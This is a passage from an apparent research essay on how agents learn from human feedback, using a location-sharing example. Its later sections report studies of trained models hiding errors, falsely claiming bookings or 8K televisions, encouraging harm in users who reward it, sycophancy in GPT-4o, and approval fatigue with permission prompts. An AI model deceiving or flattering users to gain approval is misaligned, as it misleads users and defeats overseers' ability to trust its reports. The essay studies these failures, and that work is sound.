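$$Q(s,a) = f_t + \max \mathbb{E}\left[\gamma f_{t+1} + \gamma^2 f_{t+2} + \dots\right]$$

Here $s$ is the situation, $a$ is the act, and the maximum is over everything the agent could do afterwards. Suppose Frank reacts only when the audience changes. He gives a thumbs-up when the agent narrows the audience from everyone to friends, another when the agent narrows it to Grace alone, and a thumbs-down when the agent changes it back to everyone. Each round trip gives the agent two rewards and one penalty. If γ is close to 1, the agent will keep repeating this *positive reward cycle*, because staying with Grace alone, which is what Frank wants,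 brings no further reward. The agent could also get approval by flattering Frank or hiding what it did.

Knox and Stone's method, TAMER, avoids the loop by not adding up future feedback. Knox and Stone assume that an attentive person has already considered an act's long-term effects before reacting, so the agent can treat the reaction as a complete judgment of that act. The agent learns a function $\hat H(s,a)$ that predicts the feedback for each act in each situation, and takes the act with the highest prediction. After Frank's tap, the prediction for "friends" rises towards +1. If that is now the highest of the three, the agent keeps telling his friends and has no reason to try Grace alone until Frank objects.

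In COACH, a method that MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, the tap is a judgement relative to how the agent usually behaves. The model of feedback is a quantity called the *advantage*:

$$A^{\pi}(s,a) = Q^{\pi}(s,a) - V^{\pi}(s)$$

π is the agent's current policy, which gives the probability of each act in each situation. $Q^{\pi}$ is how well things go if the agent takes act $a$ and then follows π, and $V^{\pi}$ is how well they go on average if it follows π from the start. With Frank's scores, an agent that always tells everyone averages −1, so telling friends has an advantage of 0 − (−1) = 1, and Frank approves. Once the agent always tells Grace alone, it averages 1, so telling friends has an advantage of 0 − 1 = −1, and Frank disapproves of the act he previously approved of.

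A COACH agent does not store a verdict on "friends". It uses the feedback to adjust the numbers θ (theta) that control its choices:

$$\Delta\theta = \alpha\, f\, \frac{\nabla_\theta\, \pi(s,a)}{\pi(s,a)}$$

The gradient $\nabla_\theta\,\pi$ is the direction of change in θ that makes the act more likely, and α (alpha) sets the size of the step. Dividing by π corrects for common acts getting feedback more often. Frank's tap therefore makes the agent somewhat more likely to tell his friends, but it doesn't imply that telling them is the best the agent could do.

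Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues (2013), in *Policy Shaping*, treat feedback as evidence about which act is right. If $C$ is the probability that a piece of feedback is correct, and Δ is the number of "goods" minus the number of "bads" that an act has received in a situation, then, from even odds,

$$P(a \text{ is right}) = \frac{C^{\Delta}}{C^{\Delta} + (1-C)^{\Delta}}$$

With $C$ at 0.8, Frank's tap makes it 80% likely that telling his friends is right, and a second tap would raise that to 94%. If the agent assumes that exactly one of the three options is right, the first tap raises the probability from 33% to 67%.

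Finally, the tap may be a message that Frank chose in order to teach. The agent considers whole policies that he might have in mind, and uses Bayes' rule to work out which of them best explains all the feedback so far:

$$P(\pi^* \mid h) \propto P(\pi^*) \prod_i P(f_i \mid s_i, a_i, \pi^*)$$

Here $\pi^*$ is the policy Frank wants and $h$ is the history of situations, acts and feedback. This is close to policy shaping, but the policy-shaping formula handles each situation separately. If an agent considers only two policies, "friends everywhere" and "everyone everywhere", one tap in Times Square also changes what it will do in Central Park, where it has never had feedback.

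### Incentives or messages

These accounts make different predictions about how people give feedback, so researchers can test them. *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2015) looked for positive reward cycles, which are sequences of actions that a learner can repeat for a net gain in reward. Someone who expects the learner to maximise rewards should avoid creating these cycles, while someone who uses rewards to send messages has no reason to avoid them.

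Researchers asked 39 people to train virtual dogs on a grid of nine tiles. The dog had to follow a path up the left side and along the top to a house, without stepping on the four garden tiles at the bottom right. Each person saw every possible single move, performed by a different dog each time, and responded on a scale from a mild electric shock (−1) through "do nothing" (0) to a few treats (+1). The researchers added up the feedback for a loop that follows the path most of the way, cuts back through the garden and returns to the start. The total was positive for 36 of the 39 people and averaged +1.20, so a dog seeking treats would have done best to keep repeating the loop.

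Most of these people also said that a dog would accept two scoldings to get four praises, so they had not assumed that dogs ignore future rewards. In a second experiment, 37 people trained one dog that seemed to improve over several days. On the last day, the loop's total was still positive for 24 of them, though the average had fallen to +0.67.

*People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2019) added a version with seven days of perfect behaviour before the loop. After those seven days, the loop's average total was no longer distinguishable from zero, but people still praised the correct steps along the path, so they do taper their praise, but slowly.

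The 2019 paper also tested what happens when the learner responds. The researchers gave each of 180 people one of six learning programs to train for ten "days". Four programs treated feedback as reward to maximise, and two interpreted it as messages about the right policy. People taught all six to stay on the path, but only the two that interpreted messages reliably learned to enter the house. The others walked back and forth collecting praise. In simulations, every program learned the task from a trainer who rewarded only reaching the house and punished entering the garden or walking backwards, but the human trainers didn't switch to that strategy. They gave the reward-maximising programs no less praise, and gave slightly more to the ones that planned ahead than to the ones that learned by trial and error. Programs that interpreted messages also did better when they never made random moves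 and when the learner appeared as a preschool child.

Maximising approval is therefore a poor choice for the location agent, but people did not always use "good" to mean "correct" either. The researchers grouped the 39 people by their feedback. Fifteen praised correct moves and punished incorrect ones, while 16 praised any move onto a path tile, including moves away from the house. Most of these 16 had mentioned the house when describing the goal, so they had probably understood the task. They may have been teaching "stay on the path" first, or marking what was allowed. A thumbs-up from Frank could likewise mean that telling his friends is acceptable rather than best.

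### Better than before

MacGlashan and colleagues found that people's feedback on an action depended on what the learner had done earlier. They told people that their virtual dog was already "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task because of earlier training. In the first two rounds, the dog behaved accordingly. In the third, every dog avoided the forbidden tiles but took a needlessly long route. On a scale from −50 to 50, people gave the first step of that route an average of +9.8 if their dog had been bad, −18.3 if it had been alright, and −10.8 if it had been good.

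This is a problem for policy shaping and TAMER, because both assume that feedback on an act stays the same as the agent changes. Suppose Frank praises "friends" when the agent has been telling everyone, and later objects to it when the agent has been telling only Grace. A policy-shaping agent records one "good" and one "bad" and goes back to even odds, although Frank's opinion has not changed. Knox and Stone expected people to raise their standards as an agent improves, and recommended a learning method that keeps updating. That lets the agent catch up with Frank's new standard but does not help it learn why the standard changed.

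MacGlashan and colleagues also compared COACH and TAMER on a small wheeled robot. COACH learned five behaviours in under two minutes each. TAMER learned the three simple ones but not the two that the trainer built up from simpler behaviours. One member of the research team did all the training, so the results don't show how well a less skilled trainer, such as Frank, would do.

In another demonstration, the trainer taught the TAMER robot to stay still near a ball by giving many rewards in quick succession, and to move forward when it saw only a cylinder. When both objects were present, it correctly stayed still. The trainer then rewarded it once for this, and it drove off. The single reward was smaller than the burst the robot had learned to predict, so its estimate for staying still fell below its estimate for moving. A COACH agent can't make this mistake, because any positive feedback makes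 the rewarded action more likely.

Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021), in *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, found that COACH can end up with inferior behaviour even when the feedback is the advantage. They proposed a variant and proved that it converges under that kind of feedback and two others. This is useful because an agent meeting a new person cannot know which kind it will get.

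### What silence means

Frank will give no feedback on most of what his agent does. The policy-shaping formula counts only explicit feedback, and TAMER skips moments without feedback, because the trainer may be satisfied or may have stopped watching. *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback* (Loftin, Peng and colleagues, 2015) showed that an agent can often learn from silence if it knows how the trainer tends to give feedback.

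In their model, the trainer first decides whether the act was right, and gets this wrong with probability ε (epsilon). If the trainer thinks it was right, they stay silent with probability μ⁺ (mu-plus) and otherwise praise it. If they think it was wrong, they stay silent with probability μ⁻ (mu-minus) and otherwise punish it. The probability of silence is then

$$P(\text{silence} \mid \text{right}) = (1-\varepsilon)\mu^+ + \varepsilon\mu^-$$

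$$P(\text{silence} \mid \text{wrong}) = \varepsilon\mu^+ + (1-\varepsilon)\mu^-$$

A trainer's silence is evidence about whether an act was right, unless the trainer is equally likely to be silent after right and wrong acts. Suppose a trainer never praises wrong acts or punishes right ones, and that right and wrong acts are equally likely. If the trainer praises 30% of right acts and punishes 80% of wrong ones, they are silent after 70% of right acts and 20% of wrong ones. The probability that an act met with silence was right is then 0.7 / (0.7 + 0.2), or about 78%. If the trainer instead praises 90% of right acts and punishes 10% of wrong ones, that probability is 10%.

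The model assumes that the trainer is watching. If the first trainer sees only half of what the agent does, silence follows 85% of right acts and 60% of wrong ones, and the probability that an act followed by silence was right drops from 78% to 59%. A phone agent would need a way to detect whether Frank had looked at the screen.

Loftin and colleagues tested the idea with a game in which a virtual dog chases away rats. A rat could appear at any of twelve points around the screen, and the dog ran to one of the four edges. People could reward it, punish it or do nothing. In the first two studies, which included volunteers from dog-training communities, there were 227 sessions. In 93 of them, trainers gave explicit feedback more than half the time for both right and wrong acts. In 125, they usually rewarded right acts and ignored wrong ones, while in only 6 they usually punished wrong acts and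 ignored right ones. In the remaining 3, they mostly gave no feedback.

Those proportions depend on who is training. Paid online workers training the same dog gave frequent feedback of both kinds in about 85% of sessions and relied mainly on rewards in 14%. Drawing the learner as a robot, a snake or an arrow made no significant difference. In the first volunteer study, people with more experience of training dogs relied more on rewards.

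The researchers also compared learning programs. In the first study, a program based on their model learned the correct response to all twelve positions in 53% of sessions, compared with 17% and 19% for two programs that averaged feedback as numbers. Silence did not contribute to this gain, because the program assumed it was equally likely after right and wrong responses and so ignored it. In the second study, a new version estimated during the session how often each trainer stayed silent after right and wrong responses, using positions where explicit feedback had already shown which response was right. It learned every correct response in 50% of sessions, compared with 23% for the version that ignored silence.

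A program that is wrong about whether a trainer mostly rewards or mostly punishes does worse than one that ignores the trainer's silence. In simulations with a trainer who mostly rewarded, a program that inferred the trainer's habits identified the intended behaviour after about 69 steps, while one that ignored silence needed 153. A program that assumed the trainer mostly punished failed in most runs because it interpreted every silence after a mistake as approval.

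Real trainers also make errors and change their habits. Explicit feedback was wrong about 8.5% of the time among the volunteers and 3.4% in one group of online workers. One participant described rewarding every success at first and only occasional successes later, while ignoring mistakes throughout. Silence from this person at first indicated a mistake, but gradually stopped doing so. The model does not represent this change.

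In *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers* (Cederborg, Grover and colleagues, 2015), 26 people judged recorded moves in a small version of Pac-Man and were silent about 30% of the time. The learning program did better when it counted silence as "good", even with people who had been told that it would take silence to mean it could have done better. However, the recordings showed fairly competent play, and marking every move as good also worked better than marking every move as bad. The result may therefore reflect the quality of the moves more than what people meant by silence. For example, if a trainer praises 90% of right acts and punishes 10% of wrong ones, silence makes an act 90% likely to be wrong when right and wrong acts are equally common, but only 50% likely when nine in ten acts are right.

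They also found that people were better teachers than a program that already had a winning strategy. On one board, the learner averaged 413 points with human feedback, 372 with the program's and 354 with none. The program had only one winning strategy and marked everything else as bad, while people approved of several. Griffith and colleagues had tested policy shaping only with simulated feedback that, like the program's, treated a single answer as right.

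### From a good act to a higher value

As described so far, these methods estimate which acts are good but do not produce a ranking of values. To infer a ranking, the agent has to estimate how likely Frank's reaction would be if he put privacy first, and how likely it would be if he put recognition first. This requires a value grounding, because without one the agent cannot predict what Frank would think of the act under either ranking.

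Take the thumbs-up for telling his friends. A Frank who puts recognition first would score telling everyone at 1, friends at 0 and Grace alone at −1. Telling friends is therefore never the best option, whichever value he ranks first. Suppose he taps the wrong button 20% of the time, and the agent starts at 50% for each ranking:

| What the agent takes "good" to mean | What it had been doing before | Probability of "privacy first" afterwards |
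|---|---|---|
| This was the right act | Anything | 50% |
| This was better than usual | Telling everyone | 80% |
| This was better than usual | Telling Grace alone | 20% |

If "good" means "the right act", the tap must be a mistake under both rankings, so it favours neither. If "good" means "better than usual", the same tap on the same post supports one ranking or the other, depending on what the agent did last week. An agent that logs Frank's reactions but not its own earlier behaviour lacks the information it needs to interpret them.

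Hsiung, Rosen and colleagues (2022) also learned weights from feedback in *Learning Reward Functions from a Combination of Demonstration and Evaluative Feedback*. Their agent crossed a grid of coloured cells to reach a goal while avoiding prohibited colours. It kept a weight for each of five colours and used those weights to work out how to act. When a teacher approved of a move, the agent adjusted the weights to make that move more likely, and when the teacher disapproved, it adjusted them to make the move less likely. The teacher could also name the correct move. A mix of 70% such instructions and 30% approval or disapproval gave the best balance between reaching the goal and avoiding prohibited cells.

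The teachers were simulated, and the agent could see the colour of every cell. For Frank, the equivalent would be knowing exactly how much privacy he loses with each post. The agent also did badly with a teacher who judged its moves by their long-term effect given its current behaviour. A far-sighted agent reached the goal but often broke the rules, while a short-sighted one kept the rules but rarely reached the goal. The researchers attributed this to the agent treating each reaction as a judgement of its latest move alone, when the teacher was looking much further ahead.

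Even with the right grounding, feedback from one kind of situation doesn't determine the ranking. If Frank approves whenever the agent tells only Grace his location, the agent still can't tell whether privacy or security explains his approval, just as it couldn't from watching him. He may also mind strangers knowing only when he is in a crowd. Approval has an advantage over watching here, because the agent can create a situation that separates these possibilities instead of waiting for one. It could offer to share his location with the emergency service run by strangers, both in a quiet suburb and in Times Square. Asking first would avoid exposing him, but he may react differently to a proposal than to the actual sharing.

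### Reactions in ordinary conversation

The trainers in these experiments knew they were training something, but Frank mostly just uses his phone. The closest large-scale evidence about people like him comes from conversations with language models. Asking users to rate every reply would be disruptive, so in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) searched WildChat and LMSYS, two collections of logged chatbot conversations, for feedback that users gave in passing.

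One study tested whether a model improves when it learns from what a user's reaction was about, such as a wish for clarification, as well as whether the reaction was positive or negative. The model improved on MTBench, a set of short test questions written by people, but not on WildBench, whose questions are longer and more complex and look more like ordinary use.

Follow-up messages are hard to interpret partly because a user may send the same message after a reply they liked or one they disliked. "Can you make it shorter?" may be a complaint about the last reply, or the user may have liked it and now want a version for a text message. Someone who changes the subject may be satisfied or may have given up. Silence in the dog-training game is ambiguous in the same way, but there the program can work out the trainer's habits from clear praise and punishment.

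If the title of *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) is right, a location agent could not replace Frank's reactions with a language model's prediction of them, however noisy his reactions are.

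## Where approval misleads

Frank's agent can treat his thumbs-up as evidence of how he ranks his values and then act on that ranking, or it can aim for the thumbs-up itself. The difference matters once the agent finds a way to please Frank without serving him, such as hiding a mistake. An agent that aims for approval learns to hide more when this earns a thumbs-up, while one that uses approval as evidence should ignore a thumbs-up it got by hiding something.

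### Approval-directed agents

*Approval directed agents*, an essay by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano on the website Arbital, describes a more sophisticated way to aim for approval than collecting taps. A human called Hugh oversees an agent called Arthur. For each action open to it, Arthur estimates the rating Hugh would give "if he considered it at length", and it takes the action with the highest expected rating. Hugh rarely has to rate anything, because Arthur predicts what he would say if he had hours to think, assistants, powerful computers and even the benefit of hindsight.

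Christiano's main argument for this design is that its failures are mild. If Hugh is apathetic and would rate actions carelessly, Arthur does mediocre work and Hugh notices. By contrast, an agent that pursues a slightly wrong goal has a reason to hide the problem, because Hugh would correct it if he noticed. An approval-directed agent will also normally switch off when told to, since Hugh would disapprove if it refused.

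The design also requires less of the person. In *Abstract approval-direction*, another Arbital essay, Christiano imagines an agent choosing between two boxes, one of which contains a diamond. To guide the agent, Hugh doesn't need to know where the diamond is, only which box is more likely to contain it given what the agent knows. If he had to judge whole futures instead, he would first have to settle everything he values.

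The drawback is that Arthur takes an action only if it also looks good to Hugh. If they are playing chess, Arthur will pass over a brilliant move that Hugh would consider a blunder even after long thought.

Some researchers prefer agents that infer people's goals from their behaviour. They argue that goals are simpler to learn than a person's judgement of every action, that behaviour supplies far more data than ratings do, and that an agent tied to a person's judgement can never surpass it. Christiano replies in *Learn policies or goals?*, also on Arbital, that an agent seeking the approval of aliens could start by watching them, inferring what they want and helping them get it. An approval-directed agent can therefore use inverse reinforcement learning, and needs only enough ratings to confirm that people approve of getting what they want. It can also depart from the inferred values when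 it predicts that people would object. If Frank's record suggests that he always puts privacy first, the agent can still predict that he would want paramedics to find him.

Human judgement is limited, so Christiano would let the overseer work with another approval-directed agent to evaluate what neither could alone. He doubts that anyone can reliably separate what people want from their errors, and Armstrong and Mindermann's result supports that doubt. But their result also applies to ratings, because ratings are behaviour too. Christiano accepts that defining what someone would say "upon reflection" is a hard problem for both approaches.

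Eliezer Yudkowsky, another AI safety researcher, worried, according to Christiano's comment on Arbital, that the agent would learn that people approve of whatever maximises some quantity, get the quantity slightly wrong, and then do something irreversible, such as killing its user, because that action scored highest. Christiano replied that this would be a comically bad prediction of what a person approves of, and so should be easy to avoid. Ryan Carey countered that a roughly correct model is safe only if the agent picks from the kinds of things people normally do. An agent that searches every possible action for the highest score may find a catastrophic one that its model wrongly rates as excellent.

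Christiano has a related worry about agents that learn from ratings people actually give. Training could favour actions that distort the rater's judgement merely by being seen. Christiano notes that some researchers consider this a deal-breaker.

The case for approval-direction relies on Hugh's informed and considered judgement, but Frank gives his agent feedback by tapping a small screen, usually while doing something else.

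### Seeing only part of what happened

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, studied what happens when people rate events they only partly see. Their subject was *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, the standard method of training language models towards responses that people prefer. Let $s$ be what really happened, $o(s)$ what the person saw, and $G(s)$ how good the events were by the person's own standards. The person gives each possible course of events $s'$ a probability $B(s' \mid o(s))$ and judges by the average:

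$$G_{\text{obs}}(s) = \sum_{s'} B(s' \mid o(s))\, G(s')$$

Training on this person's feedback pushes the agent towards a high $G_{\text{obs}}$, whatever happens to $G$.

Suppose Frank's agent has to tell Grace where he is. A delivered message is worth 1 to Frank and a failed one −1. If his screen shows nothing, he thinks there is an 80% chance that the message arrived, so he values a blank screen at 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. A full delivery report removes his doubt but annoys him, which lowers the value to him by 0.3.

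| What happens | What Frank sees | True value | Frank's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The message fails and the agent shows the error | An error | −1 | −1 |
| The message fails and the agent hides the error | Nothing | −1 | 0.6 |
| The message arrives | Nothing | 1 | 0.6 |
| The message arrives and the agent sends a report | A report | 0.7 | 0.7 |

An agent that learns from Frank's reactions may learn to hide its failures and pester him about its successes. Lang and colleagues call the first *deceptive inflation*: the agent makes the person overestimate the result more so that it scores better. They call the second *overjustification*: the agent does worse by the person's standards to stop them underestimating the result. They proved a theorem for cases where what happened fully determines what the person sees. If training produces a policy that looks best to the person but isn't, and the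 truly best policy looks worse, then the trained policy must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, produced deceptive inflation in a small language model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, by training it on thumbs-up and thumbs-down reactions from simulated users. In one setting, the model had to book tickets with a tool that returned an error users could not see. Users tended to react badly when the model admitted the error, so it learned to tell them that the booking had succeeded or to talk them out of the trip, for example by mentioning the weather in New York.

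### Judging before the consequences arrive

Even someone who sees everything the agent does may have to react before seeing the results. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, measured the effect of this with a shopping chatbot trained on immediate feedback from a larger language model that stood in for customers. As training went on, the simulated customers grew more satisfied while their purchases got worse. The chatbot had learned to make false claims, for example that a television had 8K resolution when none in the shop did.

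The researchers then recruited 200 people. Half used this chatbot, and the other half used one trained by a different method. Each person received a requirement, asked the chatbot about the products, decided whether to buy and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then found out whether the product met the requirement. Everyone gave a second rating, and buyers chose whether to keep the product or return it.

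The average rating for the chatbot trained on immediate feedback fell from 3.74 to 2.65, and the regret rate, based on returns, was 64%. Liang and colleagues also scored each decision −1 for a product that failed the requirement, 0 for buying nothing, and up to 1 for a suitable product at the lowest price. People who used this chatbot averaged −0.16, which is worse than if they had all bought nothing. Their first ratings did not correlate significantly with these scores.

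Thumbs-up data from real users support the same conclusion, though less clearly. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined conversations on Claude.ai, the chatbot site of the AI company Anthropic, for signs that the assistant might disempower its users in ways they would regret. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for such disempowerment had a higher rate of thumbs-up than usual. Users may react before they see the harm, but the study also allows that they may have a lasting wish to defer, in which case their approval would accurately reflect what they want.

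### Liking agreement

People may also approve of an answer because it agrees with them. *Sycophancy* is a language model's tendency to flatter users and endorse what they believe or do, even when it should correct them.

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it was too sycophantic. The updated model validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down reactions. OpenAI believed this and other changes had together weakened the main training signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It called the thumbs data "often useful", because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but said user feedback can favour agreeable answers.

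Before the release, some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway, largely because a trial with a small group of users had gone well. Those trials measure success partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down reactions, so OpenAI was checking the model with the same kind of signal that had helped to distort it. In its first statement, reproduced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

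Newer models are still sycophantic. The Decoder's *AI sycophancy makes people less likely to apologize* describes a study in *Science* by Myra Cheng, Dan Jurafsky and colleagues. They tested eleven models, including GPT-5, on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum whose readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong. On average, the models endorsed the writer's conduct in 51% of cases. In experiments with 2,405 people, one exchange with a sycophantic model reduced willingness to apologise or make amends by up to 28%, and people preferred the sycophantic models. Sycophancy also varies by topic. Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic figures showing that the company's model Claude was sycophantic in 9% of conversations in which people asked it for personal guidance, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality.

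It is less clear how much of this comes from people's approval. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examined three datasets in which people chose between responses. The share of comparisons in which people preferred the more agreeable response exceeded the share in which they preferred the less agreeable one by 10.6 percentage points in one dataset, 8.6 in another and 1.5 in the third, and ties were the most common outcome in all three. Much of the preference for agreement appeared where agreement was appropriate. But when someone made an invalid claim about a moral or personal matter, users of an open website for comparing chatbots favoured the more agreeable response by 23.4 points. Annotators recruited across five countries for a project on diverse values slightly favoured the less agreeable one, but Frank has more in common with the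 website's users.

Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested three small open models after each stage of training, using three measures of sycophancy. After learning from example answers, but before any preference training, the models already showed at least 92% of the sycophancy they showed after preference training. Preference training increased sycophancy in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average. This is good evidence against approval being the main cause of sycophancy in those models. It doesn't rule out the thumbs data, which came from people using the product, as a cause in OpenAI's case. The results also mean that an agent built on such a model may flatter Frank before he has given it any feedback.

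Knowing the user makes sycophancy worse. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues placed a profile of the user directly before a question, the rate at which 14 models agreed inappropriately rose by 7 points. An agent that learns Frank's values ends up with this kind of profile.

Training on feedback can also make a model treat users differently. Williams and colleagues simulated people who told a therapy chatbot that they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs. Only 2% of these users rewarded the chatbot for encouraging them. The model learned to recognise them from their background and encouraged them, while it gave everyone else sensible advice. Its scores on standard sycophancy tests did not change. The feedback was artificial, so we can't tell from the experiment how often this would happen with real people. But if an agent learns only from Frank, and he rewards it as those 2% did,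 there is no feedback from other users to counteract his.

Flattery also makes approval less useful as evidence. Suppose Frank would approve of a public post 60% of the time if he put recognition first and 30% of the time if he put privacy first. Starting from even odds, a thumbs-up makes "recognition first" 67% likely. Now suppose the agent adds that everyone will be impressed to see him at the Olympiad, which raises the two approval rates to 90% and 80%. The agent gets more approval, but a thumbs-up now makes "recognition first" only 53% likely.

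### Approving by habit

The best figures on habitual approval come from programmers. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can ask its user for permission before it runs a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests. Most of the commands are probably safe, so the high approval rate alone does not show carelessness.

Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work on a coding task and replaced one permission request in each session with an obviously dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users. Anthropic was also arguing for a product that replaces most of these requests with an automatic check. Still, the decline fits what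 Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

These numbers give a rough idea of how informative an approval is. If people approve about 97% of safe commands and 86% of dangerous ones, an approval multiplies the odds that a command is safe by only 1.1. A refusal is more informative. People refuse 13.6% of dangerous commands and about 3% of safe ones, so a refusal multiplies the odds of danger by 4.5. The calculation combines real users with paid testers, so only the contrast between the two multipliers is reliable. Frank's agent should likewise learn much more from an occasional refusal than from another approval.

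The form of the question may matter too. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval, so they evidently don't approve everything out of habit, though plans may also just contain more to object to. Frank might think harder about a plan for a whole trip than about the fortieth request he gets to share a location.

### Remedies

Liang and colleagues tested delayed judgement with their second chatbot. During training, a language model simulated what the customer would do next and how the purchase would turn out, and the evaluator gave feedback only after seeing the simulation. The simulated outcome did not depend on how the chatbot had described the product, so the chatbot gained nothing by raising false hopes, even if the simulation was inaccurate. People's first rating of this chatbot was 3.69, about the same as for the first chatbot. But their second rating was 3.71,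 the regret rate was 23% compared with 64% for the first chatbot, and decisions scored 0.43 compared with −0.16.

The outcome in that study was simple and quick to check. But Frank may not find out for months who saw his post, and he will never see what would have happened if the agent had told only his friends. Similarly, people in the study who bought nothing learned nothing new before their second rating.

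Rating with hindsight can also reward recklessness. In an example from *Approval directed agents*, Arthur thinks a bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing but expects Hugh to know whether it will. If Hugh gives the better choice a 1 and the other a 0, driving across has an expected rating of 0.99, no matter how deadly a collapse would be. Christiano suggests that Hugh should penalise risks that Arthur could not rule out at the time, and rate a collapse far lower than needless caution. Frank can't rate one mistake lower than another, because every thumbs-down counts the same.

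Another remedy is to show the person more. In simulations, Liang and colleagues found that showing evaluators some of the information about the outcome narrowed the gap between satisfaction and real benefit, and showing them all of it aligned the two. But those evaluators were language models, which do not tire of reading. More alerts could leave Frank as inattentive as the testers were after 50 requests. A short list of who saw his location, shown at the end of each trip, would take less of his attention.

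Williams and colleagues used a second language model to filter harmful conversations out of the training data. This stopped the booking assistant from lying about its bookings, but the assistant learned to talk users out of booking instead, which is harder to detect. Mixing in standard safety data did little to stop the therapy chatbot from encouraging harm, even when safety data made up 75% of the training data.

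The third approach keeps the same feedback but changes how the agent interprets it. If the agent knows that Frank saw a blank screen and thought there was an 80% chance that Grace had her message, it can treat his thumbs-up as a response to that belief rather than as evidence that he likes hidden errors. Lang and colleagues tried this in four small simulations in which the ordinary method always learned the wrong behaviour. It led to the best behaviour in three, though Lang and colleagues attribute one of those successes to luck.

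The method fails when the feedback lacks the necessary information. In one example, a successful software installation looks the same whether or not the agent suppressed error messages. The agent can then learn from people's feedback only how they value the two cases on average, so it could conclude that they love suppressed errors without contradicting anything they said.

Lang and colleagues also gave the method the simulated person's exact beliefs. They proved that when the feedback contains enough information, small errors about those beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred values. Frank's phone could record what was on the screen when he tapped, but it would have to estimate what he thought had happened.

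## What a sanction from another person is evidence of

Other people's reactions avoid some of these problems. Harold doesn't have to look at Frank's screen to find out that half the class knew where he was, and he has no reason to be polite to an agent that exposed him. But the agent doesn't work for Harold, so it has to decide whose values his reaction is evidence of.

### Kinds of sanction

*Classifying sanctions and designing a conceptual sanctioning process model for socio-technical systems* (Nardin, Balke-Visser and colleagues, 2016) defines a sanction as a reaction to someone breaking or keeping a norm, with the main aim of promoting compliance. An agent can't start from that definition, because it sees Harold's scowl but not his aim, and it may not know of any norm. It has to use the wider definition, which doesn't require a known norm, and infer the norm.

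Nardin and colleagues give an example in which three neighbours with solar panels sell their power together because the buyer pays more for large amounts. Mary neglects her panels, one fails, and all three get the lower price. The other two can ask her for compensation, which is a material sanction because it takes money from her. They can also criticise her, which is an expressive sanction because it conveys only what they think. Both sanctions are direct. Telling other people that Mary is unreliable is indirect, since it harms her only if those people later refuse to deal with her. Sanctions can also be positive. When George, a friend of one of the partners, steps in to save a later deal, the others can thank him or praise him to other people.

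Mary's partners might also quietly trust her less, or let the matter go because she is usually conscientious. An agent would see nothing in either case, so it couldn't tell them apart. Harold might stop inviting Frank out and never say why. People sometimes hide a sanction to avoid retaliation, so the agent hears mostly from people willing to complain openly. Reports it hears through reputation may be dishonest or leave out the circumstances.

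Even a known violation may bring no reaction. *An Agent-Centric Perspective on Norm Enforcement and Sanctions* (Yan, Nardin and colleagues, 2024) describes a programming language in which sanctions depend on the context as well as the norm. Under one example rule, Alice is fined for missing a deadline unless she is in an emergency. If nobody fines her, an observer can't conclude that the deadline didn't matter.

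Frank's own disapproval is not a sanction, even when he and Harold object to the same post, because Frank is the person the agent acts for. A bad consequence that nobody imposes is not a sanction either. If constant location updates drain Frank's battery, the agent learns something about the phone. Nardin and colleagues exclude such automatic consequences because they are not reactions intended to make anyone comply.

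### Costs and messages

Suppose Frank posts publicly about family, and Harold responds by refusing to drive him home without saying why. If Frank works out the connection, the refusal gives him a reason to avoid public posts. If Harold also says "we don't put family on the internet", he tells Frank that a norm exists and that the post broke it.

Villatoro, Andrighetto and colleagues (2011), in *Dynamic Sanctioning for Robust and Cost-Efficient Norm Compliance*, call a bare penalty "punishment" and a penalty that also communicates a norm a "sanction". They compared the two in a simulation where pairs of agents played a prisoner's dilemma. Each agent got 3 points if both cooperated, but an agent who defected against a cooperator got 5 and the cooperator got nothing. Cooperators could then penalise defectors. A penalty of 3 points makes defecting against a cooperator slightly worse than cooperating.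 At that level, penalties established cooperation only when they came with a message. Messages also cut the total cost of reaching cooperation by an average of 32%.

The result depends on how the researchers designed the agents. Each agent tracked how important the norm seemed in its group, and a penalty with a message counted three times as much towards this as a penalty alone (0.99 against 0.33). The researchers tuned these weights with data from work with experimental economists, but the simulation only shows what would happen if people responded this way. It can't confirm that they do.

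Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality*, go further and define sanctions without mentioning costs. In their theory, people act by completing patterns, much as a language model continues a text. They answer the question of what a person like them does in a situation like this one. A sanction is information from other people that reverses which of two acts is the more likely answer. If $c$ is the context, $s$ the sanction, $a'$ a public post and $a$ a message to Grace alone, then

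$$p(a' \mid c) > p(a \mid c) \quad \text{but} \quad p(a' \mid c, s) < p(a \mid c, s)$$

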